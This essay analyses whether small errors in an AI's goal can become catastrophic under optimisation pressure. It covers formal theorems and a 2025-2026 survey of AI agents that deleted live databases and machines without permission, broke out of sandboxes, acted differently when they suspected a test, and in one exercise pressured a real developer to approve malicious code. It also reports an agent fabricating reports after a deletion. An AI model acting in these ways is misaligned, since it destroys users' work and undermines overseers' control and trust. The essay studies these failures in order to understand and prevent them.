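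## How small an error of aim is enough for catastrophe

Ruthenis thinks a tiny mistake would be just as deadly as a large one, such as an electricity company rewarding its software for reducing power cuts and forgetting about blackouts.

Yudkowsky gave this idea its usual name in 2009, when he wrote that human value is "fragile". *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* summarises his examples, which are all goals with something missing. If designers forgot to tell an AI about boredom, for instance, it might create a future that repeats itself endlessly. In 2026 two groups of researchers tried to replace such examples with theorems. How alarming the theorems are depends largely on what counts as a small error.

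### One wrong state

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train an agent, test whether its goal is close enough to what people want, and release it if it passes. People give every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agent has its own scores, and the test limits how far the two sets can differ.

Once released, the agent is an optimiser, which Cross and colleagues define by its effect on probabilities. It starts with the initial probability of each state, applies an amount of optimisation pressure, *k*, and produces new probabilities. With no pressure, the probabilities don't change. More pressure never lowers the agent's average score. As the pressure grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum.

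A goal is *catastrophic* in their sense if unlimited optimisation pressure lowers average human value to the score of the worst state, from every starting point and with every kind of optimiser. The definition excludes goals that are dangerous only with some optimisers or from some starting points.

In their example, two trains are approaching a railway junction, and the agent controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight on. An unnecessary turn wastes time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

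| Setting | People's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees exactly with people about three of the four settings. Its only error is to rate the crash best of all.

What happens next depends on the optimiser. A convenient one is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which multiplies the old chance of each state by e^(k × agent's score) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

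new chance = old chance × e^(k × agent's score) ÷ sum of the same product over all states

Suppose all four settings start out equally likely. With k at 1, the crash gets e¹, or 2.72, out of a total of 8.68, which is 31 per cent. More pressure makes it much more likely:

| Pressure (k) | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
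| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At k = 10, an agent under the same pressure but with people's own scores would raise average human value to 0.87 and cause a crash about once in 9,000 runs.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, there is always a catastrophic goal that scores only one state wrongly. At the junction, the best setting scores 0.9, so a goal can wrongly score the crash higher. A test can exclude every such goal only if it requires the agent's scores to match people's in every state.

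If people do rate some states as perfect, nothing can score higher, so a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about all the perfect states as well as a terrible one. Suppose people gave 1.0 to both trains going straight. If the agent's goal also gave 1.0 to a crash, the two would tie, and the Boltzmann agent would end up causing a crash half the time. This goal would be unacceptable to any railway, but it isn't catastrophic by the definition, because a different optimiser could settle on the safe setting.

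Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. With six switches there are 64 settings, and an agent that is wrong about one setting is right about 98.4 per cent of them. That is higher than the 97 per cent confidence that proved too low for the engineer in the death ray story. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a single error is almost impossible to find by chance.

The crash is also harder for the agent to find at the larger junction. Suppose the agent scores one crash at 1.0 and every other setting at 0.9, and all the settings start out equally likely. At k = 50, which makes a crash almost certain at the small junction, the large one has a crash about once in 7,000 runs. The chance reaches a half at about k = 139 and 99.8 per cent at k = 200. An inspector who watched the agent at the large junction at k = 50 would probably approve it. Nobody knows how to convert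 a real AI's abilities into a value of k, so this arithmetic can't show how close any system is to failing in this way.

### A spike too thin for the test

The real world has far more than a million states, and they shade into one another. Cross and colleagues therefore also consider a continuous world, such as all the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test draws states at random, and the agent passes if its score very rarely differs from people's by more than a set tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that however small the tolerance and however rare the permitted exceptions, some catastrophic goal will pass.

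To build such a goal, they start with people's scores, find the state people like least, and raise its score to 1 in a narrow spike, like a flagpole at the bottom of a valley. Everywhere else they trim the highest scores by less than the tolerance, so that only the tip of the spike reaches 1. (A second spike, pointing down, keeps the scores on the same scale from 0 to 1.) Then they make the spikes so thin that the test almost never lands on one. If a spike has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning up in each test, a million tests have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. But a powerful enough optimiser will still reach the tip of the spike, and so the state people like least.

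Testing the worst state directly would barely help. The agent could score that state correctly and still have its spike at a neighbouring state, which people score almost as low.

Cross and colleagues admit that this goal is "not particularly natural". They expect that most natural goals that passed a strict test would suit people well. They have proved that catastrophic goals can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce them.

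A goal could also have the same shape in a more natural way. The spike only has to be a region the test rarely samples, and the theorem covers almost any way of choosing test states at random. Situations in which an AI could seize a country's power grid might make up much of the world it later faces, but if testers hardly ever create them, the agent can be wrong about all of them and still pass. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody can train an AI on the dangerous case itself.

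### Many small errors or one large one

These tests limit how often the agent is badly wrong, but not how large its errors can be. At the junction, the agent is wrong about only one setting, but its error there is as large as the scale allows.

The agent is much safer if all its scores are close to people's. Suppose they never differ by more than 0.1. The agent must then give at least 0.8 to both trains going straight and at most 0.1 to the crash, so it will never prefer the crash. For the crash to look as good as going straight, the errors would have to reach 0.45. In general, if no score is off by more than α, the agent's favourite state is worth at most 2α less to people than the best state, because the agent can overrate its favourite by at most α and underrate the best state by at most α.

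An agent that is slightly wrong about everything is much safer than one that is exactly right about almost everything and completely wrong about one thing. Ruthenis doesn't distinguish between these cases. If a slight error means a small error about everything, it causes a small loss even under unlimited optimisation pressure.

*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, which describes the same research in plainer language, accepts that a limit on the largest error would exclude the worst goals. But it doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit, because a change in a tiny region can take the largest error from very small to very big. That seems right for any test based on samples, since a million good results show only that large errors are rare in the kinds of situation tested, and the designers need to know that there are none.

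### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

Besides goals that omit features, Cross and colleagues study goals that include every feature people value and always count more of each as better, but trade them off at the wrong rate.

Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant run by an agent that cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. On a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. A plan is on the *frontier* if the agent can't improve on either the number of meals or satisfaction without giving up some of the other. An agent that values both will always choose a plan on the frontier, so it at least won't waste food. But they prove that any plan on the frontier is the best one according to *some* goal that values both, including the plan where the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfies nobody.

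The outcome can't be worse than the worst point on the frontier. A restaurant that serves a thousand dismal meals is better, by the owners' standards, than one that serves five hundred equally dismal ones. A goal of this kind could bring about the worst state of all only if the set of possible states had an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues also consider unnatural.

The error may have to be large to cause catastrophe. In Neth's example, an AI that gave beauty only half its proper weight still lost very little value. A complete list of what people value isn't enough to prevent disaster, but in this example adding roughly correct weights would be.

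### How much a safe goal must contain

In the March 2026 paper that introduced Goldilocks' Law, Marklund and colleagues asked how much information designers must put into a goal to make it safe for a very capable agent to pursue.

An untrained robot in a kitchen is mostly harmless. Its random movements may break a cup, but they leave most of the kitchen as its owners arranged it. A highly capable robot with a random goal is much more dangerous, because it will rearrange the kitchen into whatever state scores highest on that goal, and hardly any of the possible arrangements would be useful to a cook. A random goal therefore becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable.

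Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the goal must carry about what people want:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ a) × [t × log₂(t ÷ v) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) ÷ (1 − v))]

Here *t* is the lowest average value the designers will accept. Roughly, *v* is the value a superb agent would achieve if its goal were unrelated to what people want. Strictly, the formula adds a margin to this value for how much it varies. The *attainability*, *a*, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the situations it might find itself in. The formula uses the figure for the most attainable outcome.

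The part in square brackets is the information needed to choose one outcome well enough. With t at 0.5 and v at 0.01, this is 2.33 bits. The designers have to multiply it by 1/a because they don't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose someone sends a friend to a crowded city with a list of acceptable hotels, where each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a free room. The list needs about a thousand names. If attainability is one in a million, the goal needs the equivalent of a million names, and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits.

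That is about 290 kilobytes, or the plain text of a short novel. Language models learn from vastly more text, though much of it has little to do with what people want. Marklund and colleagues have far larger figures in mind. For a coding agent, they define an outcome as everything the agent will ever observe, including requests, data and test logs, and they guess that describing just one might take terabytes. Writing a list of millions or billions of such outcomes would be hopeless. The total calculated from the theorem depends on these guesses, which the theorem can't confirm.

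The figure of 0.01 for v is also an assumption. It implies that a superb agent with an unrelated goal would leave people with almost nothing, which is much of what the death ray argument is supposed to prove.

### Whether one outcome teaches anything about another

Another large assumption of the theorem is that the values of different outcomes are independent. If designers tell the agent that people hate having ten centimetres of water in the workshop, it learns nothing about eleven centimetres, so every outcome needs its own entry on the list.

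Nobody's preferences are like that, and machine learning would hardly work if they were. A person who knows that a friend dislikes one noisy hotel can guess that the friend would dislike other noisy hotels. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, but one group's value gives no information about another's. The formula stays the same, except that *a* now stands for the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given group.

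"The Poorly-Aimed Death Ray" argues that grouping similar outcomes is unlikely to raise attainability much, because they tend to be possible or impossible together. If a flood closes one hotel, it probably closes the others on the same street. In the extreme case, either all the outcomes in a group are possible or none are, so grouping them doesn't raise attainability at all and the minimum is still 2.3 million bits.

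At the opposite extreme, suppose each group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The agent can then reach at least one outcome in the group about 63 per cent of the time. Dividing 2.33 by 0.63 gives a minimum of just 3.7 bits.

So the same formula can require as much information as a short novel or less than a single letter, depending on how similar outcomes cluster. The more optimistic picture has some support in the case of human survival, because "everyone is still alive next year" describes an enormous group of outcomes, and a capable agent could almost always reach one of them. But the theorem requires all the outcomes in a group to have the same value, and this group also includes futures that people would find horrible. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work. Until that work is done,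 the theorem is weak evidence about systems whose main strength is generalising.

It also assumes that the designers fix the goal before the agent learns anything about its situation. The friend looking for a hotel could phone when the first few are full. An agent that asked people about outcomes it was unsure of would need a much shorter list, as long as it recognised when to ask.

### Goldilocks' Law

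The same paper's more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law, is that a limited agent can do better than no agent, even when its goal is very uninformative. In the formal version, the agent is rewarded for a high proxy score and penalised for departing from ordinary behaviour. The best balance follows the Boltzmann formula, with ordinary behaviour as the starting point.

The proof uses a proxy that consists of random noise plus a very faint copy of people's real values. Under low optimisation pressure, the noise pushes the agent in all directions and cancels out on average, while the faint copy always pushes it slightly towards what people want. The first bit of pressure therefore helps, as long as some of the behaviours that looked equally good beforehand really are better than others. Under extreme pressure, the agent goes wherever the noise is highest.

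The railway junction shows a similar rise and fall if the starting point is sensible. Suppose ordinary signallers send both trains straight 50 per cent of the time, turn only train 2 30 per cent of the time, turn only train 1 19.9 per cent of the time, and cause a crash 0.1 per cent of the time. The agent has the same faulty scores as before.

| Pressure (k) | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
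|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 23% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.02 |

Up to about k = 20, an agent that ranks a crash as the best possible outcome still improves the average outcome, because it also correctly ranks going straight above turning. But crashes have by then become 14 times as common, which the average alone does not show.

The timing of the crossover depends on how rare crashes were at the start and how highly the agent rates them, and designers may know neither. AI companies already limit pressure in rough ways, often by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour during reinforcement learning, or by stopping the training early. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers. With q at 0.1, a quantilizer could keep the chance of a crash at this junction to 1 per cent.

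### What counts as a catastrophe

Neither an average score nor a ranking of states shows when a loss becomes a catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase makes the world worse, but nobody would call that a catastrophe. In November 2026 Marklund and colleagues proposed a definition with two reference points. *Baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. *Orthogonal value* is what they would get from a future that has nothing to do with their preferences. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

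value ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

When η is 0, the world is only as good as it would have been without the agent, and when η is 1, the agent has destroyed everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

The main illustration is Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city and considers using an AI to help. The player has a phobia of spiders, so the worst possible city for them is one where every building looks like a giant spider. The game world is a thousand cells long, wide and high, and each cell can hold any of 440 kinds of block.

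Marklund and colleagues find the orthogonal value by taking the simplest future that ignores the player's wishes, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. One very simple future fills every cell with a random block, which takes 12 symbols of Python code beyond what all such programs share. Another leaves every cell full of air. Neither contains a park or a decent house, so the loss of the city is complete. But a spider building is also unlikely to appear in them, because describing one would probably take more than 12 symbols.

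In a small gridworld where both reference points could be calculated, baseline value was about 7.8 and orthogonal value was 0. About 4.1 of the difference came from people's past efforts to reach a good state, and the other 3.7 came from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent that stops further progress without undoing past progress can therefore count as partly catastrophic.

This definition fits the death ray argument better than Cross and colleagues' definition of total catastrophe, which is based on the worst possible state. An indifferent AI has no reason to build spiders. The spike in their proof sits where people's scores are lowest, so the resulting agent behaves as if it hated people, even though nobody gave it that motive. An arbitrarily wrong goal is more likely to favour a state that people find worthless than the one they dread most. That is still bad enough for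 people, since nobody would be alive in an arbitrary arrangement of the Earth's atoms.

At the railway junction, the signallers' 0.74 can serve as the baseline, and the 0.50 average from random switching can serve as the orthogonal value. At k = 50, the faulty agent has fallen about a fifth of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value, and at k = 100 it is far below both.

Marklund and colleagues had earlier set the lower reference point at roughly the value a supremely competent agent would achieve with a goal unrelated to people's preferences. They dropped it because it made the definition of catastrophe depend on what such an agent would do. That was a good decision, since people disagree about exactly that. Under the new definition, someone can agree about what a catastrophe is and still deny that an indifferent superintelligence would cause one.

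### Which goals training produces

None of these theorems gives the probability that a real AI will have a catastrophic goal. For that, researchers need to know how likely training is to produce each of the goals that would pass their tests.

A natural first attempt is a *simplicity prior*, which treats a goal as less likely the longer the program needed to describe it, typically halving the probability for each extra bit. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning favours simple solutions. This seems to count against thin spikes, because a spiked goal adds an exception to everything people value and so takes longer to describe.

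This is less reassuring once we count how many spiked goals there are. At a junction with 20 switches, naming the exceptional setting takes 20 bits, which alone makes any particular spiked goal about a million times less likely than the accurate one. But the exception could be at any of about a million settings, so the spiked goals together are less likely than the accurate one only because of the extra bits needed to express "except here". The number of extra bits depends on the programming language. If it is ten, the spiked goals together are about a thousand times less likely than the accurate one, and if it is one, they are half as likely.

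*The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up post on the same research, was meant to calculate the probability that training produces a catastrophic goal, but found that the choice of simplicity prior could make the answer as large or as small as one liked. The November definition of catastrophe has a milder form of the same problem, because somebody could invent a language in which the ideal Minecraft city is the simplest state. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect all the common ones to agree.

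A useful estimate would have to use the kind of simplicity that a real training method favours. Spikes may not be the most likely result. "Do whatever the grader rewards", which is roughly what the late checkpoints of o3 were moving towards, could well be simpler than the full set of things people value.

Researchers could begin with a junction of 20 switches, which is small enough for a computer to check every setting in moments. They could train thousands of small networks to score the settings, keep the networks that pass a fixed test, and count how many give their highest score to a setting that causes a crash. They could then make the test stricter, leave certain kinds of setting out of it, and repeat the experiment with larger networks. If crashes almost never got the highest score, even among the settings left out, the thin spike would look like a mathematical curiosity. If they got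 it in a steady share of networks however strict the test became, designers would have experimental evidence for fearing small errors, at least with that way of training.

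## What present AI systems do to things they were not told to protect

AI agents now work in people's real files, databases and servers, which contain many valuable things that their instructions don't mention. How these agents have behaved so far is relevant to two claims in the death ray argument. The first is that a capable agent damages what its instructions leave out. The second is that its aim gets worse, or at least doesn't improve, as it becomes more powerful.

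Damage is better evidence for the argument when it helps the agent finish its task, because a more capable agent would still have that reason to cause it. The gardener, for example, gained grass by filling in the pond. An agent that deletes a database because it mistook it for another gains nothing, and a more capable agent should make that mistake less often, so this kind of accident doesn't support the argument.

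### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days, and its task was to build a front end, the part that users see, for a database of business contacts. Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. When he returned to the project, the agent had deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

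According to SFist (2025), Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data, and of claiming that nobody could recover what it had deleted. Replit did recover the data, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes.

The freeze covered the database, so the instructions had not left it out. Deleting it also didn't help with the task, since a front end for contacts is useless without contacts. The most likely cause is therefore plain error. The agent's later output included the claim that it had "panicked", but a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

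### Errors and overreach in 2026

Several losses in 2026 also look like errors. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test version and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Another coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction makes a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one, so a deletion can spread much further than intended. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and reports that the deletion allegedly took 103 seconds.

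Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, while much of the internet blamed Crane. Whoever was right, nine seconds is too short for anyone to step in. The engineer in Ruthenis's story also could not use the off switch in time.

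A case from OpenAI's own offices is harder to call an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with a new family of models, describes a user who authorised the largest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), referred to here as machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it ran the clean-up on machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It ended programs that were running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

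Sol chose the wrong machines to delete, but this was not purely a mistake like confusing their names, because it knew that it hadn't found the right ones and carried on anyway. OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding work partly to overeagerness and partly to a permissive reading of instructions, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". An agent that reads instructions this way treats whatever they omit as available, much as the death ray argument predicts. Unlike Soares's broom, however, Sol didn't resist when the user told it to stop.

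Other users lost more. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, collects reports that Sol wiped nearly every file on one man's computer during a clean-up, and destroyed another's live database by running "destructive integration tests" that he hadn't requested. In every case the users had given the model full access to the machine, with no *sandbox*, a restricted area that keeps a program away from everything else. The post found no reported deletion by an agent inside OpenAI's sandbox. This supports those who want to limit an AI's effects by design, at least while the AI is no better at escaping than these agents were.

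Nobody can calculate a rate from such stories, because nobody knows how many tasks AI agents completed without harming anything. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases of damage by AI agents with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells protection against such damage.

### Harm outside a cybersecurity exercise

The incident that most resembles the argument occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute set Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond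 the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one run the model pressured a real developer to approve malicious code.

The goal was as narrow as filling a cauldron, since it concerned one piece of data on one simulated network. The developer was relevant only as a possible means of achieving it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes what happened to poor operational security and two faults in the model, one of which is a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

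In an assessment of incidents during cybersecurity testing, Anthropic examined whether the model acted as it did because it thought everything was simulated. In one transcript, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then let the model continue. It acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Like o3's broken promises, this counts against Heylighen's picture of values learned from human writing.

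Anthropic says the incidents were less serious than they might have been because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been set. This is not reassuring if the death ray argument is right, since that argument doesn't depend on an AI rebelling. The other 34 runs are more reassuring. If the models had a settled strategy of going after outsiders, they should have done it in more than one run in five, unless they found an easier way to the flag in the other runs.

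### OpenAI's scores across model generations

System cards allow a fairer comparison because a company gives successive models the same test. OpenAI built such a test after noticing that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during their work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company addressed this during reinforcement learning by having a simulated user repeatedly make edits that conflicted with the model's own, and rewarding the model for leaving the user's edits alone.

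The test measures whether a model can do a coding task without overwriting a user's changes and data, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI plants these changes and data in the model's way, so the scores don't indicate how often models overwrite things in ordinary work. The February figures below come from a copy of OpenAI's results published by the vendor OwnYourAI, the April figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and the July figures from the GPT-5.6 card.

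| Model | February 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 0.83 |

For most of this period, the models became more careful as they became more capable. The score then fell by 0.05 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, which increased the shortfall from a perfect score by about two-fifths, from 0.12 to 0.17. One innocent explanation is that OpenAI had tested earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them so that it could work more independently.

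Within the GPT-5.6 family, larger models also scored higher, with Sol at 0.83, the mid-sized Terra at 0.81 and the small Luna at 0.73. If power alone worsened an agent's aim, Sol should have scored lowest. On a stricter measure, which requires the model to finish the task correctly and leave the user's data intact, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44.

OpenAI also compared Sol with GPT-5.5 on realistic work. Each model continued unfinished coding sessions from inside the company, starting from the same point, while another model simulated the responses of the files and tools. A monitoring system graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Sol reached grade 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its real use inside the company showed a similar increase.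 OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low. It has never seen Sol reach grade 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

OpenAI suspects that persistence is part of the cause. At the highest reasoning-effort settings, Sol keeps trying for longer than its predecessor did, and the problem can be worse when its instructions stress persistence. This is probably the closest example in a commercial product of the effect of optimisation pressure, since a model that gave up at the first obstacle would leave the neighbouring machines alone whether or not it valued them.

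### From 39 per cent to 3.1

In one Anthropic test, a newer and more capable model went outside its sandbox less often than an earlier one. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and recorded how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did so in 39 per cent of scenarios. The more capable Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

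Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the model released between them, gives some idea of behaviour outside such tests. It reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls, or starting helper agents with their permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. In every case the model did this to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. At a million completions a day, that rate could still mean up to a hundred cases daily.

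So aim doesn't have to get worse as power grows. A laboratory that noticed a serious fault in its model reduced it by a factor of nearly thirteen in five months, while making the model better at most other things. Ruthenis's engineer, unlike the laboratory, had no chance to correct the aim after the first shot.

The alternative explanation is that the newer model has become better at noticing tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports Anthropic's figures from a separate set of behavioural tests. Investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to judge whether a suspicion of being tested had influenced one of its choices. They found this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic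 gives almost no estimate of how much this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A simple calculation shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose Mythos 5.2 is as reckless as Mythos 5 when it believes a situation is real, and behaves perfectly when it suspects a test. For the rate to fall from 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent, it would have to suspect a test in 92 per cent of scenarios. If it suspected one in only 43 per cent, the rate would be about 22 per cent, and better training would have to account for most of the improvement. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. But a model can consider this without acting on it, and these percentages come from different tests, so suspicion of a test and better training both remain possible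 explanations.

Opus 5.5 is weak evidence for the training explanation, because its rate is almost as low as that of Mythos 5.2 even though suspicion of a test shaped its choices less often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. Anthropic could investigate by suppressing this suspicion with its interpretability tools and rerunning the sandbox scenarios. A rate that stayed near 3 per cent would mean the models had learned restraint, while a jump back towards 39 per cent would mean they had learned to recognise tests.

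### Fewer failures that each do more damage

A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm. If an agent fails a thirteenth as often but each failure does twenty times as much damage, the expected damage rises by more than half. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026) calls this kind of combination an "alignment paradox" when summarising Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that model its best aligned so far, and also the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment.

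How much damage an agent can do depends on what people let it access as well as on its ability. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television series a few weeks before release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that months of work are gone and the show can't air. The deletion was possible because somebody trusted an agent with the server, and a much weaker agent could have run it. As agents get better at their jobs, people will presumably give them access to more servers, so each failure may do more damage even if the agents' aim improves.

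### Keeping several things in balance

None of these incidents shows whether language models have a general tendency to maximise. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *BioBlue*, a set of simple text simulations based on biology and economics. In some, the model has to keep a quantity close to a target, as a body keeps its temperature, and overshooting is as bad as falling short. In others, it has to manage more than one quantity at once, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for neglecting the rest.

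The models seemed to understand the tasks and often began well. But in some runs, after a stretch of successful steps, the model started pushing one quantity up without limit and ignored the target or the other quantities, and it usually didn't recover. Other runs stayed in balance to the end. Pihlakas and colleagues conclude that models which look balanced are still biased towards maximising a single thing.

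This resembles the death ray argument, except that the models were failing at the goal they had been given. The gardener did get more grass when the pond went, whereas runaway maximising in the simulations lowered the model's score. The failure may be more like a habit than a strategy. A language model's next move depends heavily on the text so far, and a few increases in a row might be enough to make another increase likely.

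A habit could still be dangerous in an agent that works for days without supervision. But a model would lose the habit as it got better at its assigned goal, whereas the death ray argument says that better optimisers do more damage. The models tested in *BioBlue* are now more than a year old. Repeating the tests with current models over thousands of steps would show whether the drift is disappearing as models improve.

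### Whether good behaviour carries over

Yudkowsky complains that nobody can train an AI on the dangerous case itself. If so, the AI's behaviour in that case depends on *generalisation*, meaning how far the lessons of training extend to situations that training didn't include. OpenAI's scores provide an unplanned test of this. GPT-5.3-Codex had practised leaving a user's edits alone, and did so better than its predecessor. The April card also reports a test of a related skill. After a long session, an agent has to undo its own changes in a workspace where the user has been making changes too. On that test, GPT-5.3-Codex preserved the user's work less often than its predecessor, scoring 0.08 compared with 0.18.

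The two models differ in other ways, so the training may not have caused the drop, but it evidently didn't teach a general respect for other people's work. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.53. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.5 on this skill, and it scored 0.57. Its score for perfectly undoing its own changes improved much more, from 0.18 to 0.52. A developer can repair a weakness this way only if testing reveals it in time.

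Other training seems to generalise better. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, reports experiments on older Claude models. The researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explains how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the score on that test, but separate audits showed no benefit.

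The last result should worry anyone who relies on test scores, and Cross and colleagues' theorem gives reason to fear such a result. The first result is more encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn something broader than a list of approved actions when it learns the reasons for them. This fits Thorstad's expectation that a system with wide knowledge will avoid crude mistakes about what people value.

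In the *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but his team has unusual access to the models, and the company has good reason to hope for the opposite. Lindsey and Kutasov and colleagues can both be right, because Kutasov and colleagues tested a few methods on older models, while Lindsey is describing such work in general.

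### One record, two readings

A believer in the death ray argument can point to the nine runs, the virtual machines and the finding that persistence makes overreach worse. In each case an agent with a harmless task damaged or used something outside that task to finish it. Critics can point out that the rate fell thirteenfold, that Sol scored better than the smaller models in its family, and that OpenAI's monitoring found no broader plan. Both sides could fit further evidence to their view. Believers can say that agents that behave well aren't yet powerful enough or know they are being watched, while critics can call bad behaviour a bug that the next version will fix.

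None of these systems is a superintelligence, though the same companies' models now prove famous theorems. Most of the losses affected one person or company, and some victims recovered part or all of their data. These agents could destroy only what a user had put within their reach, so they are weak evidence about an agent that could take whatever it wanted. But the argument is also about why an optimiser damages things, and that can be tested on a small scale.

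A useful test would distinguish accidental damage from damage that helps an agent finish its task. Researchers could prepare two copies of the same task, each containing a folder of somebody's photographs that the instructions never mention. The disk would have plenty of room in one copy and be nearly full in the other, so that deleting the photographs was the quickest way to finish. A careless agent would delete the photographs about equally often in both, while an indifferent optimiser would delete them mainly when it needed the space. Comparing each disk with an untouched copy, as SafeLife did with its boards, would also reveal damage nobody thought to look for.

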